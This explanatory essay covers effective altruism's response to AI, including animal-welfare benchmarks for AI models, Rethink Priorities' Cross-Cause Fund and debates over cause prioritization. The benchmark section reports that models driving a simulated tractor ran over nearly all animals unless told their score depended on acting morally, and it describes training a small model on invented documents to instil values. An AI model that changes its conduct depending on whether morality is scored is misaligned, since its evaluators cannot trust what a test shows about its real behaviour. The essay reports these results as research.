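*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will use extra fuel to spare animals. Each model directs two tractors that bring in corn. When an animal blocks the route, the model can drive over it with no penalty or swerve, which usually takes two units of fuel. It always has enough fuel to spare every animal. All nine models avoided nearly all the rocks, which damage the tractor, so they could handle the choice between swerving and driving on.

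In one version, the instructions say that the score depends partly on whether the model behaves as a moral agent, without defining what is moral. The other version doesn't mention morality.

| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
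| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable result |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn and killed only three animals in 712 encounters, so sparing animals did little to reduce the harvest. But Claude Sonnet 5 drove over more animals when swerving used more fuel, from over 17 percent at one unit to 39 percent at eight. Models with reasoning turned on did much better, but only if the instructions mentioned morality.

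Every model killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, perhaps because farmed animals are someone's property, but wild animals got more consideration in the conversations that Luong and colleagues scored. How a model treats an animal therefore depends on the situation, and a good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on another. Of the four models on the leaderboards for both the travel and tractor tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test.

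Nearly all of these benchmarks come from the same few people. Jasmine Brazilek of the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) worked on ANIMA, the pressure test, the travel test and the tractor test. The group publishes its tests, so other researchers can run them, and the travel and tractor tests need no AI judge. CaML's *Open Welfare Alignment Evals for Frontier Models* describes CompassionBench, a public leaderboard meant to test each major model within days of its release. None of these tests measures whether users change their views or diets after talking to a model, so the claim that AI will shape public attitudes to animals is still only an argument.

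### Writing animals into AI values

Bollard also worries that AI could preserve today's morality. According to a quotation on the podcast directory fyyd, he thinks AI that learns from human behavior may treat mass cruelty as tolerable as long as nobody sees it. Advocates hope to prevent this by persuading AI companies to include animals in their model specs.

The experiments suggest that a clause about animals could work, at least while it is in a model's context. When Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues changed the travel agency into an ethical company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. In the tractor game, telling Claude Sonnet 5 that its score depended on how it treated animals cut its kill rate from 19 percent to 0.6 percent. A spec that names animals might therefore protect them much better than one that only includes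 a general instruction to be good.

Instructions can also lose their effect easily. Four extra lines about how to operate the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3 percent to 18 percent. Filler text of the same length had no such effect. Companies give their AI agents long operating instructions, so a single sentence about morality may have little effect.

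Training might make the concern last longer. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained copies of a small Llama model on about 3,000 invented documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. These copies scored 77 percent on ANIMA, compared with 40 percent for copies trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text, however, so the comparison isn't clean. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. An AI company would therefore have to preserve the effect through the rest of training, and nobody yet knows whether it would last in a much more capable system.

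*Assert, don't describe* (2026) looks for ways advocates could influence models through their writing. It trained an even smaller Llama model on pairs of passages that differed in one feature of style, and nine of ten features changed how strongly the model favored animals. The paper's main advice is in its title. But an article is a tiny part of a leading company's training data, so the effect on its models could be far smaller.

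Advocates may find it hard to get companies to act. MacAskill's approach to AI character favors broad, uncontroversial values, and many people would find criticism of meat-eating controversial. A clause against needless cruelty has a better chance of being adopted than one that tells a model to oppose farming. Governments could also ask companies to test their models. According to Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risk to non-human welfare among the systemic risks that companies should consider, although it doesn't require any particular benchmark.

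### Sentient Futures

The main organization in this field is Sentient Futures, which started in 2023 as AI for Animals. It builds a community of people who might work on the future of animals and other sentient beings. The EA Forum's *Sentient Futures* lists an online course, a San Francisco residency, conferences and a monthly newsletter. Its biggest conference in 2025 drew more than 300 people. Max Taylor, a researcher at Animal Charity Evaluators, helps write the newsletter.

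Sentient Futures has also adapted the tabletop exercise behind *AI 2027*. In one game in Warsaw, players took on roles in a scenario about AGI and animals and negotiated for three hours over four rounds. A game like this can help advocates notice plans that depend on the world staying the same, but it can't show which future is likely.

Its incubator gives people a mentor and a few weeks to build a project. The first round ran for eight weeks, from February to April 2026, with 39 mentors. *Project Incubator Showcase, Day 2* (2026) lists talks on 20 projects about AI and animals. The first day covered subjects such as digital minds. A second round was due to run for ten weeks, from August 31 to November 9.

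The travel benchmark is among the incubator's clearest results, because Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues thank the incubator for supporting their work. Sentient Futures argues in *Funding compute/API costs for Incubator projects* that such projects could also help with AI safety, since an AI that learns to ignore beings because of their species might later ignore people for some other reason. That is possible, but the travel and tractor experiments don't test it.

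A skeptic on the EA Forum asked when this work would help actual animals, and whether Sentient Futures had found any other opportunity like its work on the EU's AI Act. The reply was that nothing else was as concrete, but the group was building a field and its conversations had changed some people's minds. The skeptic thought such gradual preparation was at odds with calling the problem urgent. If transformative AI is five years away, a new field has little time to produce specialists and might do better to focus on the few people who write model specs now.

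### Advocates who favor proven campaigns

Some advocates want to keep the focus on present suffering. In May 2026, a popular EA Forum post urged people not to look for new problems to spend the coming wave of donations on while existing suffering still needed money. An earlier post argued that AI doesn't excuse people from helping animals. Someone can hold either view and still think AI will matter. A campaigner who knows how to win reforms may do more good with an extra million dollars than a researcher who doesn't yet know what to ask of an AI company.

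Animal Charity Evaluators takes AI seriously but still recommends charities with established programs. Its *Announcing ACE's 2025 Charity Recommendations* includes Animal Welfare Observatory in Spain; Sinergia Animal, which works in Latin America and Asia; and Aquatic Life Institute. Rethink Priorities likewise works on AI in fish farming while looking for people to start projects in neglected areas of animal welfare.

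*How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* notes that some preparations are useful whenever AGI arrives. Contacts at AI companies and better alternative proteins, for example, would still be valuable in 20 years. Such preparations are the easiest to justify to a skeptic. Work on how animals would fare on other planets is much harder to justify, because it helps only if several uncertain things happen.

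An early AI transition strengthens the case for some ordinary campaigns. Most farmed chickens live for only weeks or months, so those alive today will die long before anyone knows whether AI ended factory farming. A reform that takes effect next year can help the chickens that come after them. A ten-year pledge may take effect too late, so it has to do enough good to justify that risk. A change to a model spec has to survive several generations of AI to have the lasting effect its supporters hope for.

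## How do researchers who still compare all causes handle AI?

A donor choosing between a cage-free reform, a shipment of malaria nets and a change to an AI model spec has to compare the benefits to hens, children and future generations. Only a handful of researchers make such comparisons professionally. The best-known group is the Worldview Investigations Team at Rethink Priorities, which studies how a donor's values and attitude to risk change the ranking of projects. Rethink Priorities published a software tool for comparing causes in 2023, and since May 2026 it has used a newer model to distribute donations.

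### One unit for three kinds of good

The 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model estimates what a dollar achieves in global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk. It accepts ranges for uncertain inputs, then repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates an outcome each time, which produces a spread of possible results. Rethink Priorities built it partly to test whether people who maximize expected value must always put existential risk first.

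Rethink Priorities (2023) found that the most promising animal welfare projects had a much higher expected value than the leading health projects, though with somewhat more uncertainty. The results for existential risk depended mostly on extreme values of a few poorly known inputs. One reader thought this was predictable, because the assumed size of the future outweighs everything else in the calculation. Rethink Priorities said the tool it used was inadequate for definitive comparisons.

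The newer model first used a year of human life as its common unit and now uses a year lived with a disability. Other benefits, such as doubling someone's income for a year or sparing a chicken a year of suffering, get a weight relative to that unit. Before anyone applies the weights, the researchers must estimate how much of each benefit a dollar buys.

For health projects, researchers can start from GiveWell's published analyses. Estimates for hens take more guesswork. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities averaged two estimates for The Humane League, which runs cage-free campaigns. The first came from Animal Charity Evaluators, which had estimated that this work helped between 2 and 44 hens per dollar. Duffy used an average of 14 for that range. The second came from the League's own report, which gave 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024. Duffy multiplied that by 6 to 15, because the report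 left out the benefit of getting hens out of cages years sooner, then cut the result by 70 percent, because new money probably achieves less than past money did. The combined estimate was about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, asked why only one of the two figures had been cut, since both describe past spending. He thought the other should be cut too, but by less. Cutting both by the full 70 percent would roughly halve the estimate. Duffy agreed that the value of the next dollar was what mattered, but said she hadn't found a good estimate of it.

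At least people can count hens. The estimate for AI safety has the form:

value per dollar = (cut in the chance of catastrophe per dollar) × (expected length of the future if people avoid it) × (value of each year)

Nobody has measured the first factor, and the second depends on what happens after the present danger. Rethink Priorities mostly assumes a Time of Perils, after which the risk of extinction drops. If it drops to one in a million per year, civilization lasts a million years on average. If it instead stays at one in 500 per year forever, civilization lasts 500 years on average, and the same dollar of AI safety work is worth 2,000 times less. The researchers acknowledge that the Time of Perils pattern may not hold, but chose it partly because it makes the calculation manageable and partly because it is a common view among people who work on these risks.

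### Risk aversion and the chance of achieving nothing

Many donors don't value a long shot and a sure thing equally, even when the two have the same expected value. Suppose an AI project has a 1 percent chance of saving 100,000 years of life and otherwise achieves nothing, while a health project certainly saves 100 years for the same money. The AI project has ten times the expected value. But a donor who ignored the best 2.5 percent of possible outcomes would value the AI project at zero and choose the health project.

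Rethink Priorities uses a milder version of this rule, in which outcomes above the 97.5th percentile count for less and less. Its researchers say the threshold is a judgment call and that a different one would have produced different results. They also model donors who give extra weight to avoiding harm. Such donors might refuse to fund work on catastrophic risks that could make those risks worse, especially if they care about the far future, where the damage would be permanent.

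Animal work carries a different risk because the animals' welfare may not matter at all. *Rethink Priorities' Methodology* separates the chance that a chicken's welfare matters from how much it matters if it does. Helping a chicken that certainly suffers half as much as a human has the same expected value as helping one that has a 50% chance of suffering as much as a human and otherwise doesn't suffer. A donor who especially wants to avoid achieving nothing will prefer to help the first. Even so, an earlier Rethink Priorities study found cage-free campaigns cost-effective under nearly all the kinds and levels of risk aversion it considered.

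### The moral parliament

Donors are often unsure which values to hold, so Rethink Priorities built the Moral Parliament tool. The user gives each ethical view a weight, much like a party's share of seats, and picks a method for turning the disagreement into a budget. One method multiplies each view's score for a project by that view's weight and adds the results. Another, Nash bargaining, treats the views as negotiating delegates and picks the budget that maximizes the product of their gains, each raised to the power of that delegate's weight.

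A made-up example shows how much depends on the method. A donor has $100 and gives 60 percent weight to a view that values humans and animals in this century and discounts long shots, and 40 percent to a view that values only the far future. The scores below are units of good per dollar, and they don't fall as spending rises. The last two columns apply earlier estimates of how much value nets and a nine-year cage-free pledge lose when the yearly chance of the AI transition rises from 2 to 10 percent, if nothing survives it.

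| | Far-future view | Present-focused view, 2% a year | Present-focused view, 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Cage-free pledge | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| AI safety | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

At the 2 percent rate, AI safety scores 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 under the weighted sum and the pledge scores 0.6 × 30 = 18, so AI safety gets all $100. Under Nash bargaining, the donor chooses the amounts C for the pledge and A for AI safety, adding up to $100, that maximize (30 × C)^0.6 × (1,000 × A)^0.4. This gives $60 to the pledge and $40 to AI safety. Changing the 1,000 to a billion would not change this split, because it would multiply every possible product by the same factor.

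At the 10 percent rate, nets rank above hens on the present-focused view, so bargaining moves that view's $60 from hens to nets. AI safety still gets $40, but halving the far-future view's weight would halve that share. A donor who trusted both methods equally could average them and give AI safety $70.

The comparison depends heavily on the zero for AI safety in the present-focused columns, but an AI catastrophe would kill people who are alive now. Greaves and MacAskill use a 0.1 percent risk and assume that $1 billion would cut it by a hundredth of its size. At that rate, $100 would save 0.008 lives among the 8 billion people alive today, about a third of what they estimate for bednets. If the risk were 5 percent, the median in the surveys they cite, AI safety would save 16 times as many lives as bednets, without counting anyone unborn. That assumes the next billion dollars would still cut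 the risk by a hundredth, which is harder to believe now that the field receives so much more money. A donor who distrusts long shots could still score AI safety near zero, because any one gift will almost certainly change nothing.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities (2026) announced its Cross-Cause Fund on May 20. The fund pools donations and passes them on to eight other funds without charging a fee.

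| Cause area | Funds that receive money | What the model counts |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | GiveWell All Grants Fund, Lead Exposure Action Fund | Years of life saved, years of illness or disability averted, one-year doublings of income |
| Animal welfare | EA Animal Welfare Fund, two funds run by the Navigation Fund | Years of suffering averted, by species |
| Global catastrophic risks | Longview Philanthropy's funds for AI and for nuclear weapons policy, Sentinel Bio | Expected years of life saved |

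The model scores each fund under 14 worldviews, which differ in how they weigh animals, the future and risk. It then allocates a hypothetical $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time the fund receives money. At launch the researchers ran this allocation with nine ways of combining the worldviews and averaged the results, but they now use six.

At launch, animal welfare received 46 percent, according to a reader who questioned the figure, which leaves 54 percent for global health and catastrophic risks together. Another reader put the EA Animal Welfare Fund's share at 13 percent. *Rethink Priorities' Frequently asked questions* explains that animal projects help very large numbers at low cost, and that their effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Animals don't get everything because some worldviews give them little weight, others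 favor the long-term future, and health funds can absorb more money before their returns fall. Rethink Priorities is less confident in the split among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons than in the rest, because it depends on how much each contributes to total extinction risk.

The first round distributed a little over $700,000, less than one $2 million step. The fund treats each gift as part of a much larger pool, so it splits the gift as it would split $200 million. That makes sense if other donors follow the same split. If they don't, a small gift might do more good in the one or two funds that score highest at the start.

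### A flat discount for AI

At launch, the model accounted for AI timelines by cutting the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI risk by 40 percent. The cut covered both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that AI would make the work irrelevant. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, said he had informally asked several people, including some at AI companies, what discount seemed right and then used his own judgment. He called the figure an approximation without a rigorous model behind it.

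The reader who questioned the 46 percent doubted that ordinary animal projects deserved that much money, given AI progress. Davis answered that raising the discount to 90 percent doesn't substantially change the share for animals. It moves little extra money to AI and reduces the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. Similarly, in the parliament example, a worldview skeptical of long shots still directs money to something else, however little that achieves.

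That result is less trustworthy than it seems. A higher chance of an AI catastrophe should also make preventing one more valuable, which a discount on everything else leaves out. A uniform cut also can't change how bed nets compare with hen welfare work. But an early transition would reduce the value of seasonal malaria medicine very little and remove most of the value of a nine-year pledge, so a 40 percent cut to both is too large for the first and far too small for the second. Davis said he would like to allow for different time periods in each cause area.

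Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher on the team, had already argued against replacing the claim that AI makes other work useless with a milder rule, such as halving its value. AI could also worsen a problem or raise the stakes of decisions people make now, which would make some work more valuable. In the forum discussion *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, one participant gave biological weapons as an example. If AI gives people who want to make these weapons the knowledge they now lack, some projects that guard against such weapons look much better.

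Rethink Priorities has since replaced the flat cut with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to help, and it models extinction separately. This is a better design, but each multiplier is still a best guess. The fund's own calculation also applies the same multipliers to all 14 worldviews, so the worldviews differ on chickens and risk but not on how AI will affect each fund. Donors who disagree can enter their own figures in Donor Compass, a public version of the model.

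The fund's advice on when to give depends on when transformative AI is expected. Rethink Priorities thinks transformative AI is plausible within the coming decade and suggests that donors who don't mind risk consider saving a decent part of their money for later. It advises donors who worry about AI safety, or who think AI will take longer, to give more now.

### Who chooses the weights?

Many replies to the announcement were about values. Grilo objected that the lowest nonzero setting for animals in the Donor Compass quiz sets a shrimp's value at 0.1 percent of a human's. Someone who weighted animals by neuron count would choose a figure a thousand times smaller. Davis replied that the quiz was a simplification and that the advanced mode accepts any weight. Another reader noted that the default settings give consequentialism a weight of 60 percent and leave out the moral theory he holds.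 Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it uses only rough proxies for theories that don't judge actions by their outcomes.

A third reader asked whether everything depends on giving the period beyond 500 years zero weight or slightly more. The researchers agreed that the result can be sensitive to this choice. They limit the effect by including five worldviews, with 30 percent of the total weight, that ignore everything more than 100 years away. This keeps one assumption about the far future from deciding the whole budget, but the amount AI safety receives then depends partly on the 30 percent figure, which no evidence can settle.

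Nick Laing raised the possibility of bias, since he thought the team leaned toward animal welfare and catastrophic risks. He noted that Davis used to help manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund, one of the recipients. Rethink Priorities disclosed in its announcement that it had received grants from that fund, Longview and the Navigation Fund. Davis said that the project's leader had started out in global health and that no EA organization was unbiased on this question, which was why his had published its assumptions. He asked critics to point to specific choices they thought were wrong.

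Publishing the inputs does make that possible, as Grilo's question about the hens showed. It helps less with AI, where a critic who doubts the assumed effect of a dollar on extinction risk has no better figure to offer. A sensitivity analysis would at least show how much the shares change with that assumption, but Rethink Priorities is still preparing its detailed one.

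## Is general cause comparison still worth doing?

Few people do the research that the Cross-Cause Fund depends on, and probably fewer do it now than in early 2025, when Rethink Priorities counted them. Rethink Priorities' *Doing Prioritization Better* estimated that ten organizations spent 89 percent of their prioritization labor within single causes, 9 percent comparing whole causes and 2 percent on cross-cause work. It suggested that EA might be "radically misallocating" its efforts. Some people who work on AI safety see no problem, because they think EA has already found the most important cause and anyone still comparing causes would do more good by working on AI.

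### How much of this work is left?

Rethink Priorities counted about 39 researchers among GiveWell's 77 employees and classed all their work as comparison inside global health. At Animal Charity Evaluators, it counted 12 of about 16 employees, leaving out four in operations. At GovAI, it counted 32 full-time equivalents (FTEs), made up of 22 staff outside operations, 20 affiliates at 15 percent of full time, and about seven FTEs for people on three-month fellowships. It checked some figures with the organizations in short conversations and calls the estimates rough.

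The choice of whom to count affects the result more than small errors in the headcounts do. Open Philanthropy's 59 FTEs of within-cause work include about 45 grantmakers, who do much besides ranking projects, and GovAI's 32 FTEs mostly study threats from AI. Without those two groups, the share of labor that went beyond a single cause rises from 11 percent to 16. But most of that labor was at GPI, which worked mainly on the theory of comparing causes and rarely compared particular ones, so a donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety would have found little of it directly useful.

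Before 80,000 Hours pivoted, the researchers counted three of its FTEs as comparing causes, one as doing cross-cause work and one as doing within-cause work, such as deciding which jobs at AI companies to list. After the announcement, they moved all five into the within-cause column. GPI closed a few months later. The table recalculates the shares from the researchers' figures, assuming nothing else has changed.

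| | FTEs on comparisons beyond one cause | All prioritization FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 80,000 Hours pivot | 27.5 | 221.6 | 12% |
| After the pivot | 23.5 | 221.6 | 11% |
| After GPI closed | 7.1 | 201.0 | 3.5% |
| If half of GPI's work continued elsewhere | 15.3 | 211.3 | 7% |

GPI's closure removed about four times as much of this labor as the 80,000 Hours pivot did. The last row allows for former GPI staff who have kept working on the same questions, though nobody knows the true fraction. Forethought, where MacAskill now works, is not among the ten organizations.

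Of the 7.1 FTEs that remain, 5.2 are at Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy had only 1.5, including some of its leaders' time. That is roughly one full-time person for every $500 million a year it had to divide among causes.

### Does the count depend on how people divide causes?

One reader objected that these percentages depend on how finely people divide causes. For example, research comparing wild animals with farmed animals is work within a cause if animal welfare counts as one cause, but it is cause prioritization if wild and farmed animals count as two. If every intervention were its own cause, there would be no distinction between the two kinds of research.

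AI makes the definition of a cause a practical problem. Staff at 80,000 Hours still compare AI-enabled coups, misaligned AI and the welfare of digital minds. Rethink Priorities counts that as work within one cause, but on MacAskill's list of 16 areas it is a comparison of three. Counted that way, the turn toward AI may not have reduced the total amount of cause comparison at all.

The Rethink Priorities team answered that finer divisions would change the labels more than the substance. Someone who compares plant-based meat with corporate campaigns still hasn't compared either with nuclear security. The reader replied that work accepted as cause prioritization often has the same limit, since a comparison of present people with future people involves only human welfare. The team agreed that there was a real tension and that such work could reasonably be described in more than one way.

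The reader also suggested that narrow rankings could add up to a broad one. If some researchers find that farmed animals should come before poor people, and others find that wild animals should come before farmed ones, then wild animals should come before poor people. The team doubted that this often works. Researchers who compare wild with farmed animals may argue about scale and tractability without estimating the good done per dollar, so nobody can connect their ranking to one that compares AI with pandemics. Standards of evidence also differ. Global health researchers favor well-tested programs, while people who work on catastrophic risks accept speculative ones with a high expected value.

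The reader thought the team's result was probably robust. That seems right for comparisons among the old cause areas, because very few people are paid to ask whether the next million dollars should go to hen welfare or AI safety, whatever the work is called. But the count is a poor guide to how many people compare the newer AI causes with one another.

### The case for stopping

In a footnote to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill describes an argument for stopping general cause comparison that he rejects but often hears from people in AI safety. On this view, EA gave people a useful head start by helping them see how important AI would be about ten years before everyone else, but they have now found "the key thing of our time" and no longer need EA's tools for exploration.

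If AI matters more than everything else by a wide margin, further comparison will usually confirm the ranking people already have, and it takes time that researchers could spend on AI. Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, has written that short timelines leave less room for debate and exploration and increase the need to act quickly under uncertainty. She understands why this saddens some people but thinks it fits EA's purpose, which was always to do good as well as to think about it.

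Specialists also have practical advantages. They can learn one field thoroughly and reuse its data and methods, while a generalist has to follow several fields and know people in each. Donors outside EA often prefer to give within a cause they already care about, so a specialist's advice may move more money.

Another reader of *Doing Prioritization Better* thought it had understated the uncertainty in broad comparisons. If a chicken's welfare matters between 0.01 and 0.9 times as much as a human's, a campaign that frees ten hens per dollar is twice as good as one that frees five anywhere in that range. But the estimated value of either campaign relative to malaria nets varies 90-fold.

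Rethink Priorities replied that refusing to compare causes doesn't remove the uncertainty. A donor who gives only to hen campaigns has chosen hens over children without examining the choice. That is a good reply to someone who hasn't picked a cause, but it doesn't show that more research would narrow the 90-fold range. If research can't narrow it, the donor may as well choose now and hire specialists.

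### Did 80,000 Hours declare the analysis finished?

The sharpest public argument about stopping cause comparison concerned 80,000 Hours. In *the soul of ea is in trouble*, the forum writer Mjreard describes its pivot to AI as "effectively saying the analysis is done." The organization's main purpose had been to give practical advice on which problems and projects to choose, which Mjreard considers the core of EA.

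Supporters of the change said it was more honest, because groups that promoted EA had long judged their success by how many people went to work on AI. Mjreard replied that this assumes the answer. If the aim was to do the most good, comparing causes mattered because it could have shown that a particular person should work on animals, or that some assumption in the case for AI was wrong.

Mjreard's larger worry is that people who pursue a means for long enough forget what it was for. "AI safety" can refer to almost anything, including work to make AI less racist or to stop petty scams. BlueDot trains people for the field, and a reading on AI risks in one of its courses covers copyright and malfunctioning self-driving cars before catastrophes. Mjreard had met people who finished the course and seemed unaware of existential risk. A commenter added that an organization might hire staff for their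 connections outside EA and gradually take on their priorities, so that by the time it had the influence to reduce catastrophic risks, it would no longer want to.

Koehler shared several of these worries but thought Mjreard had misdescribed 80,000 Hours. She argued that nobody can aim directly at the good, so every organization picks an intermediate goal. For years 80,000 Hours aimed at career changes, and now it aims to help people make AGI go well. Under its internal plan, the website would ideally make readers aware of what AI could do, teach them to think in terms of impact and scale, and help them change jobs. Teaching all of that makes the site more complicated and will lose some readers. Koehler accepts this because she doesn't want people to take just any job with "AI safety" in its title.

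She also reported that Bowerman had spent several weeks working out which problems within AI most needed more people. The staff had argued about how much those problems differed in importance, and about whether people must settle the rights of digital minds before AI becomes extremely powerful. She therefore told Mjreard that "the analysis, as you say, is not done."

Her reply settles part of the dispute, since 80,000 Hours still compares problems and agrees with Mjreard that the choice of work within AI matters enormously. But all her examples compare options within AI. She said she would love to see more cause prioritization research, yet her own organization had largely stopped researching careers outside AI. If AI stopped being the best cause, someone else would probably have to notice first.

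### The case for continuing

Cause rankings go out of date when the world changes quickly. MacAskill plans to focus on AI for about five years and then reassess. Someone who chose a cause in 2025 because they expected AI to surpass people soon will need a new comparison if that takes decades, and the skills to make one take time to rebuild. MacAskill also warns that social movements tend to get stuck, as environmentalists did when they kept opposing nuclear power.

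He has an economic argument too. He suggests treating the good that EA does as a product:

good done = (quality of EA's ideas and institutions) × (money)^a × (labor)^(1−a)

Better judgment multiplies the good that money and labor do, so it becomes more valuable as they grow. For Coefficient Giving, getting 1 percent more good out of each dollar would be worth about $20 million in 2026, up from less than $7 million in 2024. MacAskill says he isn't an economist, and he expects later money to do less good than earlier money, which would make the increase smaller. He also thinks the best options are so much better than the rest that a slightly wrong focus could mean doing a tenth as much good.

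How useful it is to compare causes depends partly on how much projects vary within them. Suppose AI projects average 10 units of good per dollar and health projects average 1. If projects in both causes range from half the average to twice the average, the worst AI project, at 5, beats the best health project, at 2, and donors can just pick the better cause. But if the best projects are 100 times as good as their cause's average, the best health project does 100 units, ten times as much as the average AI project. Donors would then gain more from comparing individual projects across causes, which got only 2 percent of the labor. Rethink Priorities lists this variation among the things researchers should measure next.

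It also recommends concentrating on one cause for anyone who is very sure of their values and of the facts, or who can draw on exceptional funding or expertise in that cause. During rapid technological change, it recommends quick, shallow studies of many causes.

One reader of *Doing Prioritization Better* complained that people working on AI had been slow to respond to politics, and that others in EA had been slow to take AGI into account. A member of the Rethink Priorities team replied that movements also falter when they pivot too fast, moving money and infrastructure toward a promising idea before anyone has tested it. Established priorities often reflect insight that took years to accumulate. That warning applies to a rush toward space governance as much as to a rush toward AI safety. It is also a reason to keep people who compare causes, since they could notice a hasty change as well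 as a late one.

### Who looks for new causes?

Ranking known causes won't find a cause that nobody has listed. According to MacAskill, hardly anyone is now trying to work out which new areas EA should enter, because people are busy with the problems they already have. He thinks this explains why few people promote the new AI causes, even though many who work on AI agree that these causes matter.

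A critic on the EA Forum went further and argued that EA has no working way to add new causes. The critic observed that most of the 9 percent goes to ranking causes already on the list. CEARCH comes closest to being an exception. It is a tiny group that searches for causes through desk research, but it has no way for a doctor or engineer to send in what they have noticed at work.

The critic's history of how causes enter EA supports part of this. Usually a large funder takes a personal interest, or the idea first gains prestige elsewhere. People connected to EA saw early that cities could build more housing if they changed their rules, and some wrote about it on the Forum, but housing reform became an EA priority only after Berger funded a full-time organizer. Ideas weren't scarce. Open Philanthropy's 2022 prize contest for new causes drew more than 150 entries, even though it was limited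 to the Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio, and the Future Fund's call for project ideas drew nearly 1,000.

The critic therefore wanted people whose job is to develop rough ideas and bring them to funders. EA once spent $100,000 on a contest for criticism of itself. The critic proposed matching this with "green-teaming," in which people first build the strongest version of an unfamiliar idea and only then look for its flaws.

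Someone who helps run the Forum thought the critic was too confident and gave examples of success. A post about eradicating screwworm, a parasite that eats live animals, seems to have helped start an organization. Another, on the dangers of interstellar travel, apparently got its writer a job at Forethought. EA Funds paid Alfredo Parra for six months of work on extreme human pain, and he later founded a group called ClusterFree. The same person suggested that local EA groups could search for causes at almost no cost. The critic replied that nobody suggests research within causes should be unpaid side work.

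These examples show that an outsider's idea can get through, but neither side knows how many good ones don't. One inexpensive test would be to review the 1,150 or so entries to the same 2022 contests and check how many describe problems that funders now take seriously, and whether anyone acted on them at the time.

### What donors still want to know

In November 2025, Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues asked Forum readers in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* what they would need to know before giving away $20 million. The researchers, several from Rethink Priorities, worried that comparing the three traditional causes might miss important considerations about AI.

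Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, replied that he knew exactly how he would spend the money and had no particular questions. More research would help someone in that position only if it could change their mind.

Others asked questions whose answers would change where they give. Kevin Xia asked how likely it is that if AI goes well for humans, it also goes well for animals. If that is very likely, ordinary AI safety work may also be the best way to help animals. If not, animal advocates need separate projects. Another reader asked how much good the next $10 million, $50 million, $100 million or $500 million would do in each cause. Natalie Bauman asked how to compare AI governance with malaria control, and whether a donor who funds health institutions should switch to alignment research if timelines shorten.

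Noah Birnbaum asked how to compare the new AI causes with one another. He observed that people tend to enter each one because the numbers look enormous, as they do for nearly all of the causes. He also asked how much EA's reputation would suffer if the movement committed entirely to AI and turned out to be wrong.

More research wouldn't resolve every disagreement in the thread. Grilo wanted studies of the welfare of soil animals and microorganisms, which are so numerous that effects on them could outweigh the other effects of most projects. Parra answered that he wouldn't fund work to prevent pinpricks, however many there were, while people are being tortured. Grilo thinks enough mild pain can always outweigh a shorter period of extreme pain. They disagree about how to add up suffering, which studies of soil animals wouldn't settle.

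Readers have kept the discussion going in 2026, mostly as volunteers. In January, Tremlett (2026), in *Propose a debate topic*, invited them to choose the subject of the Forum's next debate week. Earlier debate weeks covered whether AI welfare should be an EA priority and whether an extra $100 million would do more good for animals or for global health. In June, The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, posted a prototype tool that collects such questions from the Forum and LessWrong and lets people rate them. These efforts cost little and reach many people, but they don't replace the full-time staff who have left, because work such as estimating how many hens a dollar helps takes a researcher days or weeks.

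### When is another comparison worth its cost?

Research on causes has value only if it changes where resources go. Rethink Priorities proposed measuring this value for each type of prioritization. A simple version is:

value of the research = (money that could move) × (chance the present ranking is wrong) × (chance the research finds the mistake) × (extra good per dollar moved)

Suppose a funder spends $1 billion a year on AI and would move $200 million of it to another cause if the evidence were good enough. The funder is 95 percent sure that AI is the best cause. If that is wrong, some other cause is three times as good, so each dollar moved there adds as much value as two extra dollars spent on AI. A year of research has a 10 percent chance of finding the mistake. The research is worth $200 million × 0.05 × 0.10 × 2, or $2 million. Seven researchers at $200,000 each would cost $1.4 million,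 so they are worth hiring, though not by much. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows what the answer depends on.

| Change to the example | Value of a year's research |
|---|---|
| None | $2 million |
| The funder is 99 percent sure | $0.4 million |
| The answer takes five years, and the AI transition has a 10 percent yearly rate of arrival | $1.2 million |
| When AI really is best, research has a 1 percent chance of wrongly sending the money to a cause a third as good | $0.7 million |
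| $1 billion could move instead of $200 million | $10 million |

The fourth row best supports people who distrust broad comparisons. When the present ranking is probably right, research has many chances to mislead and few to help, so even a small rate of false alarms can cancel most of its value. That rate may be much higher than 1 percent for comparisons that rest on intuition. The cost may also be higher than the salaries. If each of these researchers would do $1 million worth of good in a year of AI safety work, hiring them to compare causes costs $7 million, and the research would be worthwhile only in the last row.

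General cause comparison is worth continuing if a large sum is still uncommitted and a study can give a fairly reliable answer within months. The expected gifts from AI company employees could be such a sum, since many of the donors haven't yet chosen their causes. A group of seven could give them quick comparisons of particular projects, and could repeat the work whenever forecasts or funding changed enough to alter the ranking. It makes sense to stop if the people deciding are nearly certain about AI, if funders won't move their money whatever the research finds, or if the research is too slow or unreliable to trust. The case for stopping applies well to a safety researcher with scarce skills and no money to allocate.
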